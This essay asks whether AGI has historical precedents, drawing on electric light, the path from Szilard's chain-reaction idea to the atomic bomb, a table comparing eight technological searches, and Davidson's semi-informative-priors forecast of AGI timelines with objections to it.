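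Edison's Pearl Street station began supplying customers in lower Manhattan on 4 September 1882. By the late 1880s, the British engineer Killingworth Hedges wrote in *Central-Station Electric Lighting* that distributing electricity from a central station was "also a commercial success". Williams still had a point about cost, at least in Britain, where gas remained cheaper for decades.

### What sort of precedent this is for AGI

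Electric light is a precedent for overcoming practical obstacles to something already known to be possible. More than 70 years before Edison's lamp, Davy had shown that current could produce light. The remaining questions were whether a lamp could last, whether one generator could power many lamps, and whether anyone could afford electric lighting.

AGI would be in the same position if an existing AI system already showed general intelligence, however weak or expensive. Large language models are the most obvious candidates because of their breadth, and Agüera y Arcas already counts the first of them as AGI.

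Critics say that these systems lack something essential, such as the efficient learning that Bach wants, and even Hassabis lists unsolved problems. Present systems demonstrate the effect, as Davy did for electric light, if these gaps are engineering problems like the short life of an early filament, but they demonstrate much less if the gaps mean that the systems are not thinking.

The history of electric light also has an example of that second possibility. In 1709 Francis Hawksbee pumped the air out of a glass globe, spun it and rubbed it with his hand, and it glowed. Schroeder reports that people called this "electric light" and that it caused great excitement at the Royal Society. But the glow came from thin gas rather than from a hot solid, as it did in Edison's lamp. In 1879 Higgs dismissed lamps based on glowing gas as too feeble for any ordinary purpose, though a commercial one arrived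 in 1904. Hawksbee's globe was evidence that electricity could make light, but it would have been a poor guide to how Edison's lamp would work.

Everyone in the room could see that Davy's platinum was producing light, and later inventors could measure their progress by a lamp's brightness in candles and its life in hours. People who disagree about AI often can't agree on what the equivalent observation would be, so we can't use this precedent to determine whether anyone has already made it.

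Preece's deductions were valid, but one of his premises treated the limits of his day's equipment as permanent. Landgrebe and Smith's argument that AGI is impossible, and a separate claimed proof that AGI cannot be learned from data, need checking for similar premises, though they may have none. The argument against perpetual motion machines, for example, rests on the conservation of energy, which no improvement in equipment has got around. Preece's argument is famous because it failed, so it is not evidence of how often impossibility arguments are wrong.

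## Nuclear weapons: a prediction from theory

Nobody had seen a nuclear chain reaction when the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of one in 1933, whereas people had seen fire and glowing wires before they could put either to use. (Uranium deposits in what is now Gabon had sustained a chain reaction about two billion years earlier, but scientists didn't discover this until 1972.) Physicists had to work out from theory and small experiments whether an atomic bomb was possible, and some took precautions before they knew the answer.

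### Energy with no way to release it

By 1903 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had estimated that a decaying radioactive atom gives off at least 20,000 times as much energy as a molecule in any chemical reaction, and perhaps a million times as much. But physicists found no way to speed up the decay.

Soddy wrote about this energy for the public, and H. G. Wells used his work in *The World Set Free*, a novel written in 1913. Szilard describes reading it in 1932 in his *Reminiscences* (1968). In the novel, scientists discover artificial radioactivity in 1933, industry learns to use atomic energy, and a war in 1956 destroys the world's major cities with atomic bombs. The first date was off by only a few weeks, since Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie announced artificial radioactivity early in 1934. Wells had learned from Soddy that the energy existed, but he had to make up a way to release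 it. His bombs contain an invented element that goes on exploding for weeks, and they don't use a chain reaction.

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, by then the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from atoms were "the merest moonshine". He was right about the methods of the time. Physicists transformed atoms by firing charged particles at them, and almost all the particles missed the nucleus or bounced off because its positive charge repelled them. A single hit could release more energy than the particle carried, but the experiment as a whole used far more than it produced. Rutherford also said, in a passage that Szilard's editors quote, that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use, which doesn't follow from the inefficiency of one method.

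Rutherford may not have been entirely sincere. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) mentions evidence that he privately warned a War Office minister that nuclear energy might one day decide wars, and that he may have been trying to discourage people from pursuing it. Either way, anyone relying on his public statements would have been misled.

### The chain reaction

The neutron, discovered in 1932, has no charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. Szilard read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper. He recalled that he was crossing Southampton Row when he realised that if an atom of some element split when hit by a neutron and released two neutrons, those two could split two more atoms, releasing four neutrons, and so on. Ord notes some dispute about which day this happened and how much of the idea Szilard had at first.

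Whether such a reaction grows depends on the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of further splits that each split causes. Suppose 1,000 atoms split at the start. If k is 0.9, only about 5 atoms split fifty generations later, and the reaction soon dies out. If k is 1.1, about 117,000 split. If k is exactly 1, the reaction continues at a steady rate.

A lump of an element that releases two neutrons per split has a k below 2, because some neutrons escape through the surface and others get absorbed without splitting anything. A bigger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share escapes. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material for which k reaches 1. Szilard included this idea in his 1934 patent application.

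A bomb needs a k well above 1. Suppose k is 2 and the material is uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that physicists later found they needed. One kilogram contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms. If the reaction starts with one atom splitting and the number of splits doubles each generation, all of them split in about 81 generations, since 2⁸¹ is about 2.4 × 10²⁴. At 10 nanoseconds per generation, this takes about 0.8 microseconds.

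Half of the atoms split in the last generation, and 99.9% in the last ten. A bomb that blows itself apart slightly too early therefore loses most of its energy. In reality, a kilogram on its own wouldn't explode, because too many neutrons would escape. Little Boy, the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, contained 64 kilograms of uranium, of which somewhat less than one kilogram split.

### Five years without the right element

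In 1933 Szilard could predict only that a chain reaction would work if a suitable element existed. He first suspected beryllium, because its listed mass suggested that it could break apart and release a neutron. But the published mass of helium used in the comparison was wrong, and beryllium turned out to be stable.

Szilard then wanted to hire someone to test all 92 known elements. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the £2,000 this would cost and couldn't. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard he would have no luck in England with "such fantastic ideas". In 1938 Szilard tested indium, which had been behaving strangely, and found an explanation for its behavior that didn't involve splitting. On 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty, which had been keeping his patent secret, to withdraw it because he couldn't make the process work.

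That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were finishing a paper reporting that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two, which they called fission. Szilard heard about this in January and cancelled his withdrawal of the patent.

Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without knowing it. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome did it first, but thought they were making new elements heavier than uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might be breaking up, but she offered no proof, and few people paid attention. Szilard's 1934 patent application had named uranium as an example of the unstable elements a chain reaction would need. A search through all 92 elements might have found the answer years earlier.

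### From fission to k

Once physicists knew about fission, the chain reaction was much easier to think of. Ord writes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of it independently within about a week. They still didn't know whether a splitting uranium nucleus released any neutrons, or how many.

Szilard tested this with Walter Zinn at Columbia University on 3 March 1939. He put a gram of radium inside a block of beryllium to produce slow neutrons, which they aimed at uranium. They looked for fast neutrons, which could only have come from fission, and found them in one afternoon. In April, Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published a count of about 3.5 neutrons per fission. The modern figure is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction if few neutrons are lost.

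Only 0.7% of ordinary uranium is uranium-235, which splits easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. A reactor can compensate for this by slowing the neutrons, since slow ones are much better at splitting uranium-235. Szilard and Fermi tried using water to slow them and at first thought they had succeeded. Then the physicist George Placzek pointed out that the water absorbed too many neutrons, and that using less of it would make the uranium absorb more. Szilard turned to graphite instead.

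A bomb seemed to require separating uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium, which is chemically identical to it. Niels Bohr said in 1939 that this could never be done without turning the United States into "one huge factory".

The amount of uranium-235 needed was therefore crucial. In February 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Britain, calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams for nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons. They reported this in a secret memorandum to the British government, which formed the MAUD committee to investigate. The table compares the early estimates with the actual figures.

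| Quantity | Uranium-235 |
|---|---:|
| Frisch and Peierls's critical mass, 1940 | about 0.6 kg |
| Frisch and Peierls's proposed bomb, 1940 | 5 kg |
| MAUD committee's proposed bomb, 1941 | 10 kg |
| Actual critical mass of a bare sphere | about 50 kg |
| Actual critical mass in Little Boy, which reflected neutrons back | under about 26 kg |
| Amount in Little Boy | about 51 kg |

Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was more than 80 times too low, mainly because they greatly overestimated how easily fast neutrons split uranium-235. The radius of their sphere was only about four times too small, but mass increases with the cube of the radius. Their conclusion still held because the true figure was kilograms rather than tons. Francis Perrin in Paris had published an estimate of 44 tons in 1939. Ord presents this as a figure for uranium-235, but it was probably for natural uranium.

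The cost estimates were also far too low. The MAUD report estimated that a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times that. The whole US programme cost $1.83 billion and employed over 125,000 people at its peak. Bohr joked that it had turned the whole country into a factory, as he had predicted, but it took only about 0.4% of US economic output in its most expensive year. The United States was rich enough to build the bomb despite the underestimate.

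Researchers also ruled out methods that worked. British and German scientists both measured graphite incorrectly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and concluded that it wouldn't work in reactors. The Americans corrected the British, but the Germans never found their mistake. Soviet scientists measured graphite correctly but considered only an even mixture of uranium and graphite, which doesn't work with natural uranium, although lumps of uranium spaced through the graphite do. American, British and Soviet teams all gave up on centrifuges for separating uranium, yet small teams made them work after the war with fairly minor changes.

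Meanwhile, Fermi's group was measuring k with test piles of graphite and uranium. The piles were too small to sustain a reaction, so the group used the neutrons inside to calculate what k would be if the pile were infinitely large. In 1941 it was about 0.87. With purer materials and a better arrangement, it passed 1 in the summer of 1942. On 2 December that year, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, the group completed a pile large enough for k to reach 1 even with neutrons escaping from its edges. They let k rise to about 1.0006. The reaction then doubled about every two minutes, rather than every 10 nanoseconds, because a small fraction of the neutrons from fission come out seconds late, and with k this close to 1 the reaction couldn't grow without them.

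The pile proved that people could start and control a chain reaction, but a bomb had to work much faster. Reactors also make plutonium, which can fuel a bomb and is easier to separate than uranium-235. Reactor plutonium contains an impurity that sets off the chain reaction early, so the designers had to crush the plutonium with precisely shaped explosives. The Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 showed that this worked. The United States used the simpler uranium design on Hiroshima three weeks later without testing it first.

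### Precautions before anyone knew

Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie on 2 February 1939, a month before his own neutron experiment, to suggest that physicists keep any such results from the Germans. He had also asked Isidor Rabi to pass the same request to Fermi, Rabi's colleague at Columbia. Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him why, Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, by which he meant ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent isn't remote if it means that we may die of it.

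Szilard recorded this story about twenty years later, so the wording may not be exact. He thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative but meant different things by it. For Fermi, it meant playing down a dramatic result until there was evidence for it. For Szilard, it meant assuming that the chain reaction would work and taking precautions. Ord heard the same confusion in discussions of AI safety, where AI researchers call it "conservative" to assume that progress won't be faster than expected and safety researchers call it "conservative" to assume that it will.

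Fermi wanted to publish the Columbia results, but Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, and he accepted the decision. They then learned that Joliot-Curie's team had already sent its first paper to *Nature*. Szilard still wanted to hold back, but the head of the physics department decided to publish, partly because Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois, whom Szilard had told in confidence, already knew the results.

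His later efforts worked better. He persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite was suitable for reactors, and another physicist, Louis Turner, to hold back a paper on what we now call plutonium. Katja Grace studied these efforts in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, to check whether Szilard really was an example of someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives her main conclusions, with the warning that nobody had separately vetted them:

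- Szilard correctly predicted the chain reaction, the enormous power of the bomb and its possible importance in a war with Germany.
- His secret patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.
- His other secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project, on average, but this may not have mattered much because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.
- His and Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt led to a government committee, but the committee doesn't seem to have caused the later expansion of the US programme.

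So Szilard was better at predicting the bomb than at influencing what happened. Even keeping the graphite measurement secret may not have made a difference, because Soviet scientists published an accurate one in 1940 and the Germans apparently overlooked it. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb.

In the summer of 1942, before the Chicago pile had run, some physicists looked into whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Teller noticed that the explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth. It might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the heat they released might make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk this.

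Fusion could spread through the air only if it heated the air faster than the air lost heat, mainly by radiation. Further calculations convinced Teller and his colleagues that the air would always lose heat faster. The danger had seemed real only because Teller had started from very pessimistic assumptions.

Ord praises the physicists for checking but isn't satisfied with how they did it. Wartime secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from reviewing the work, and the people doing it wanted the bomb to be safe to test. He also points to the 1954 test of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, which yielded three times the 5 megatons American scientists had expected. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. Ord suggests that a second team should have studied the atmosphere problem independently, and that another should have looked for the best arguments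 against going ahead.

This example matters to the sceptic's argument about AGI because these physicists studied how a bomb might go wrong three years before anyone had built one. Their calculation was useful because they knew enough about nuclear reactions to work out what it would take for the air to burn. A theory of how the device works isn't always available, and AI safety researchers have to consider systems whose design nobody knows yet.

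### What AI writers take from the case

The computer scientist Stuart Russell retells the story of Rutherford and Szilard in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In his account, atomic energy went from impossible to essentially solved in less than a day. He concludes that we shouldn't rely on human ingenuity failing to produce AGI.

The story is a good example of a leading expert being wrong about his own field, but "essentially solved" is too strong. Szilard had thought of a mechanism but had no element to use it with. He spent five years looking for one and gave up just as other people found one by accident. Ord draws a similar lesson to Russell's, that dismissals by prominent experts are weaker evidence than they seem, because history has many examples of ideas that experts ridiculed shortly before they came true. But those examples, like Preece's argument against electric light, are famous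 because the experts were wrong, so they don't show how often such dismissals are wrong.

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses Fermi rather than Rutherford as its main nuclear example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was replying to people who thought AGI was too far off to be worth preparing for yet. He says that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before Fermi produced one himself. He adds that Fermi may have said in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years away, but admits that he has lost the source.

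Yudkowsky's explanation is that people judge how far away a technology is by how hard it seems with the tools they have. Not seeing how to do something feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. He accepts that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. His argument is therefore a reason to distrust confident predictions that AGI is distant, but it doesn't show that AGI is near, or even possible.

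The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, apparently because each person saw that the others looked calm. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everyone know that it is now acceptable to leave. He expects no equivalent for AGI, because after any impressive result people can say the task was easier than they had thought, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.

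*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks what physical argument Fermi could have had for the low estimate behind his "Nuts!" It suggests that the idea may just have felt crazy to him. But it omits the discovery of fission, which came between Szilard's idea in 1933 and the conversation with Fermi. By then, Fermi had thought of the chain reaction himself and was about to test for it. His ten per cent was a guess about a number that nobody had measured yet. The guess was poor, but an experiment corrected it within weeks.

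This is also the biggest difference between the bomb and AGI. As the technology analyst Benedict Evans has pointed out, physicists had a theory of fission after 1939. From that theory, they knew to measure k, which had to reach 1. When Fermi's group measured 0.87, they knew roughly how far they had to go. AI researchers have plenty of benchmarks, and some measure the length of task that a system can complete, much like the "t-AGI" definition. But researchers have no theory that predicts what score on any benchmark would indicate general intelligence, or whether current methods can reach it.

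One reply is that the lack of a theory makes the technology more dangerous. A commenter on *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AGI's builders are more likely to make safety mistakes than the bomb's builders were, because they understand their technology less well. That may be true, but it doesn't show that AGI can be built.

A better reply is that Szilard didn't have a measurable threshold either, at least until fission was discovered. In 1934 he could describe a critical mass but couldn't calculate one for any real material. A sceptic could have pointed out that no known element did what he needed, but that wasn't evidence that no such element existed, and uranium was already splitting in Fermi's laboratory. So the lack of a measurable threshold for AGI today doesn't show that AGI is impossible.

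It doesn't make AGI more likely, either. Szilard had good reasons to keep his patent secret in 1934, but he would have had the same reasons if uranium had released too few neutrons for a bomb to work.

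## Whether the search for AGI has a precedent

The strongest version of the claim that AGI has no precedent starts from the fact that AI researchers can't measure how close they are to AGI, whereas by 1942 Fermi's group could measure how close it was to a chain reaction. On this view, people have built many things that experts had dismissed, but the builders of rockets and atomic bombs could work out from a theory what they needed, and nobody has a theory of what AGI needs.

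Evans, in *Ways to think about AGI* (2024), makes this argument by comparing AGI with the Apollo programme. Engineers in the 1960s knew why rockets go up, what would happen if they made one 25% bigger, and how far away the Moon was. Evans thinks Isaac Newton could, in principle, have checked the plans for the Saturn rocket given its weight, thrust and fuel. Nobody can do the same for AGI, because nobody knows why large language models work so well, how much better they can get, or how much better they would have to be. Evans mentions nuclear fission only in passing, as a contrast to AGI, but the physicists' theory of the multiplication factor k supports his argument equally well.

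Some people reply that AI is still at an experimental stage and that the theory will come later, as Newton came after Galileo. Evans answers that we can see AI improving but still don't know how far it is from AGI, like people watching a rocket go up without knowing how far away the Moon is.

He leaves open the possibility of AGI. He writes that it doesn't appear to break any law of physics, and when he asks whether language models will get there, he answers "Maybe, yes!" He may see things differently now, because AI has changed a great deal since 2024. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a 2026 passage by him, but it is about how little most people use OpenAI's products and has no bearing on whether anyone has a theory of intelligence.

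### Eight searches compared

Besides following a theory, people can guide a search by copying something in nature or improving a version that partly works. The table shows which of these three options people had in each of eight searches. For the searches that succeeded, it shows what they had shortly before they succeeded.

| Search | Natural specimen? | Theory? | Partial version? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
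| Making fire | Yes, wildfires | No | Yes, fires kept alight | Succeeded |
| Electric light | Only lightning | Partly: circuits, but not why hot solids glow as they do | Yes, arc lamps and short-lived bulbs | Succeeded |
| Nuclear weapons | None known | Yes | Only a slow chain reaction | Succeeded |
| Powered flight | Yes, birds | Partly | Yes, gliders and small models | Succeeded |
| Turning lead into gold | No | A wrong one | No | Failed by chemistry; physicists later made traces |
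| Fusion power | Yes, the Sun | Yes | Yes, bombs and brief experiments | No power station yet |
| Perpetual motion | No | Yes, and it forbids the goal | No | Failed |
| AGI | The human brain, if a computer can match it | No | Disputed | Open |

**Powered flight.** Birds proved that something heavier than air could fly, but they also led inventors to build flapping wings, which failed. Around 1800 the English landowner George Cayley realized that a machine could use a fixed wing for lift and a separate source of thrust. Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides in the 1890s and died after crashing on one of them. The Wright brothers found that the published figures for lift were unreliable, so they tested small wings in their own wind tunnel. They flew under power in December 1903 without a mathematical theory of why wings produce lift.

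Alchemists tried for more than a thousand years to turn lead into gold with furnaces and acids. The goal was possible in principle, but their methods couldn't achieve it because chemical reactions rearrange atoms without changing one element into another. Nuclear reactions can change lead into gold. In 2025, physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported that lead nuclei passing close to each other in its collider had produced about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018. Together these would weigh about 29 trillionths of a gram, so the process isn't a practical source of gold.

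**Fusion power.** The Sun shines because light nuclei in its core join together and release energy. Hydrogen bombs released fusion energy in 1952. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson calculated how hot and dense a fuel would have to be, and for how long, to give out more energy than it took in. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California hit a fuel capsule with about 2 megajoules of laser light and got about 3 megajoules back, but the lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid.

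Inventors spent centuries trying to build perpetual motion machines, which would do work forever without fuel. In the 1840s physicists established that energy is conserved, so no machine can put out more energy than it takes in. Another kind of perpetual motion machine would run only on heat from its surroundings, but the second law of thermodynamics rules that out. Neither kind can work, whatever method the inventor uses.

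These cases weaken Evans's argument if it is meant as a reason to doubt that anyone can build AGI. People made fire with no theory and flew with an incomplete one. Fusion researchers have had a theory and a numerical target for about 70 years, and they still don't have a power station. So a theory is neither necessary nor enough to build a technology. Evans's argument is stronger when applied to prediction, since without a theory nobody can calculate how much work is left, though fusion researchers got this badly wrong even with one.

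A theory mattered most for nuclear weapons, where physicists had no specimen to copy and no small bomb to improve. Every successful search in the table had a theory, a specimen or an early version to improve. AGI has no theory, so it needs at least one of the other two, and sceptics have a better argument if they can show that it lacks all three. A sceptic who thinks that brains do something no computer can do, and that language models only imitate thinking, will see AGI as a search with nothing to guide it, much like alchemy. Someone who rejects both claims will see it as more like flight in the 1890s.

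Flight is the closest match of the eight on that second view. The main difference from AI research, as with electric light, is that Lilienthal could tell when he had partly succeeded. Alchemists were in a position closer to that of AI researchers. They had recipes for colouring cheap metals to look like gold, and some took the colour as a sign of progress, though a yellow alloy was no closer to being gold than lead was. We can easily identify the real partial successes now because we know how the searches ended.

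The table can't provide a base rate for how often searches like this one succeed. Eight cases are too few, and some, such as perpetual motion, are in it because their known outcomes make a good contrast.

### The sceptics who were right

People who argue that AGI is coming sometimes list experts who wrongly dismissed an idea, such as Preece and Rutherford, but leave out the experts who were right. If experts dismissed 100 ideas and 95 of them never worked, a writer collecting famous mistakes would list only the other five, and readers would see experts proved wrong every time.

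One forgotten success is the French Academy of Sciences' announcement in 1775 that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines. Physicists hadn't yet established the conservation of energy, so the academy was relying largely on a long record of failure, and it was right. Leonardo da Vinci had reached the same view almost three centuries earlier. *The Control Problem*, a forum essay, quotes him telling the seekers of perpetual motion to take their place with the alchemists. Leonardo also spent years designing flying machines, many of them with flapping wings. People did eventually fly, but they used a different method.

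The essay is about whether anyone can keep AGI safe, not whether anyone can build it. It lists searches for things that turned out to be impossible, including a database spread over many computers that always stays both consistent and available, even when the network between them breaks. It also mentions flight and Moon rockets, which seemed impossible but weren't. The essay acknowledges that, going by these cases alone, safe AGI could belong to either group, and a list like this can support little more than that. It concludes that no method could keep AGI safe, but bases this on the limits of control systems rather than on history.

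Optimists have also made mistakes that are now forgotten. Evans recalls that in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky claimed that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Evans calls it a basic fallacy to argue that because people were wrong about one technology, they must be wrong about another. In his view, the experts' record is a reason to be cautious about trusting them, but it doesn't show whether they are now too optimistic or too pessimistic.

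A fairer test would start with past predictions and check whether they came true. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, suggests collecting technologies that people predicted between 1850 and 1920 and that seemed crazy at the time, then counting how many were developed. He left this for future research and used much rougher comparisons in his own forecast of AGI.

### Forecasting something that has never happened

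In his report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, Tom Davidson tried to estimate the chance that someone would build AGI by 2036. He asked what a person should expect if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and had since heard only how much effort researchers were making and that they hadn't succeeded yet.

He started from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far. Under the rule, each day is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and before the first trial every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely for that chance. If the first n trials all fail, the rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success on the next one.

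If each of the 64 years of AI research counts as a failed trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is unreasonably high for such an ambitious project.

Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a number that the forecaster chooses, the first-trial probability f. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

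1/(n + 1/f)

When f is 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. Davidson preferred 1/300, which gives the project an even chance of succeeding within 299 years. After 64 years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/364.

So 64 years of failure reduce the yearly chance of AGI only from about 0.33% to 0.27%. Someone who expected the work to take centuries has no reason to be surprised that it isn't finished after 64. Multiplying the chances of failure in each of the next 16 years gives 363/379, which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

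(The full version of the formula has another setting, for how strongly each failure counts. If each one counts double, the chance for the next year is 1/428 rather than 1/364.)

Nearly everything depends on f. An f of 1/1000 gives 1.5% by 2036, while 1/100 gives 8.9%. Davidson used four reference classes to choose it:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build.** He lists 11 past achievements, which took a median of 75 years. He draws a cautious estimate of 1/300 from them and an optimistic one of 1/50. He considers this class the most informative, but admits that a list of successful fields is a biased sample and says he tried to allow for this in the cautious figure.
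- **Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020.** If a method gives all of them a good chance, it will predict an implausible number of breakthroughs. Davidson assumes that there were ten such projects and that fewer than 0.5 of them would succeed in a decade, and gets an upper limit of 1/100.
- **Developments that transformed work and society.** Assuming that there have been two in history, he gets an upper limit of 1/130.
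- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians resolve an open one with a probability of about 1/170 a year. Davidson has better data for this class than for any other, but he also thinks it has the least to do with AGI.

The report's reviewers suggested other reference classes. One was very hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, making cheap gold from lead and flying to the Moon. Of these six, only flying to the Moon has been achieved, so this class would support scepticism, though adding ordinary flight and talking to people on other continents would raise the success rate. Another was the time between an idea and its realisation, such as from Babbage to Alan Turing for computers, or from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers for flight. Davidson wasn't sure what values of f these classes would produce.

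He also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total work that AI researchers had done, or in the computing power behind the largest AI system, instead of as a calendar year. Both were growing fast, so many more trials would fit into the years before 2036. His central estimates rose to 8% with researchers' work and 15% with computing power.

He averaged these approaches and assumed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. His final estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

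A sceptic might date the search from well before 1956. The forum commenter who brought up Babbage would start in the 1840s, and people wanted to automate their work long before that. If the count starts in 5000 BC and f is 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 0.2%. But a year in ancient Egypt saw far less technical progress than a recent one. When Davidson weighted each year by its technical progress, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 amounted to only 139 modern ones, and the chance went back up to 3.1%.

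### Objections to the forecast

In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, the economist Robin Hanson (2020) complained about the report's presentation. He wrote that a reader who trusts the author of an ideal mathematical paper can get its assumptions and conclusions from the introduction, but in a less ideal paper has to search the whole text for key assumptions. This matters here because the report's conclusions depend mostly on its assumptions.

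Another academic reviewer disliked expressing this kind of uncertainty as a single probability. We would give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin we know is fair and to a coin we know nothing about, even though we know much more about the first. Davidson partly deals with this by averaging over many versions of his model, but a reader who sees only "8%" still can't tell how little evidence is behind it.

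A third objection is to the idea of trials. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model with diagrams, and a commenter on the forum version of that explanation called it "useless", because AI research had no clear-cut first trial that could have a probability of success. Davidson agrees that research isn't literally a series of trials. He replies that his inputs drive the results much more than the trials do, and he tested this with a model in which AGI requires several separate breakthroughs. With two of them, the 4.2% chance becomes 5.4%, and with a hundred it becomes 6.9%. (It rises because he kept the chance of success within the first 100 years the same, which moves some of the probability from the early years to later ones.)

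That defends the formula well, but not the number that goes into it. Davidson calls all four of his arguments for f "fairly weak" and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. His report is most useful for checking whether a forecaster's opinions are consistent. For example, someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 far below 1% can't justify it by pointing to the failures so far. They must have thought from the start that the project would probably take thousands of years, and they need to give a reason for that.

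Events since 2021 have made the forecast less useful, mainly because it leaves out developments such as ChatGPT. The person in isolation would hear only about six more failures. In the simple version with f at 1/300, going from 64 failures to 70 lowers the probability from 1/364 to 1/370. Davidson calculated that his 8% would fall to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI.

Davidson deliberately excluded this sort of evidence because he wanted a starting point that forecasters could adjust after looking at actual AI systems. He acknowledged that some people would consider this evidence the most important. In 2021 the adjustment could be fairly small. He thought AI systems were nowhere near conducting scientific research or running a company, which he saw as a reason to lower the chance of AGI in the next few years. Anyone starting from his figure in 2026 has to reassess what AI systems can do, and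 that assessment will probably matter more than the figure.

His forecasts of spending on computing power also need replacing. His central forecast was that the most expensive AI system of 2036 would use $1 billion worth of computing power.

Examining the systems themselves hasn't produced agreement either. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reviews the year's evidence, including a claim that AI tools have hit programming like a "magnitude-9 earthquake". It finds that nothing so far has clearly settled the disagreements between optimists and sceptics about AGI.

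### Does failure so far suggest that AGI is impossible?

Davidson mainly asked when AGI might arrive. The same kind of reasoning can also address whether it can arrive at all. Let p be the probability, judged before the search began, that AGI is possible. Let s be the probability that researchers would have succeeded by now if it is possible.

The search could have failed in two ways. Either AGI is possible and researchers haven't managed it yet, which has probability p(1 − s), or it is impossible, which has probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 − ps. After the failure, the probability that AGI is possible is therefore

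p(1 − s)/(1 − ps)

If p is 0.9 and s is 0.5, this is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The table shows how the result changes with s for a person who started at 90%.

| Chance of success by now, if AGI is possible | Chance that AGI is possible, after failure |
|---:|---:|
| 18% | 88% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |

The first row uses Davidson's preferred f of 1/300, which gives researchers about an 18% chance of succeeding within 64 years. He ran a similar calculation for someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, and found that 64 years of failure raised that probability only to 23%. With f at 1/10, it rose to 67%, and he took such a large jump as a sign that 1/10 was too optimistic to begin with.

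Sceptics can treat the failure so far as strong evidence that AGI is impossible only if they believe it would have been fairly easy to build if it were possible. Most of them believe the opposite. If AGI would be extremely hard to build, then s is small, and we would expect failure at this stage whether or not AGI is possible.

How strongly a failed search counts as evidence of impossibility also depends on the methods tried. Perpetual motion inventors tried wheels, weights, magnets and water for centuries, so if any such machine were possible, one of them would probably have found it. Their failure was good evidence even before a theory explained it. The alchemists failed for longer, but they had practically no chance of success, because no amount of chemistry could have worked. Their record was strong evidence against making gold by chemistry, but almost no evidence against making it by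 other means.

Like the alchemists, AI researchers may have lacked the means to succeed for much of their field's history. Davidson considered counting failures only from 2000, when, by one estimate, computing power comparable to the human brain's first cost less than about $1 billion. If AGI needs that much computing power, researchers in the 1960s had no chance of building it, however good their ideas were, and only the failures since 2000 are significant evidence about whether AGI is possible.

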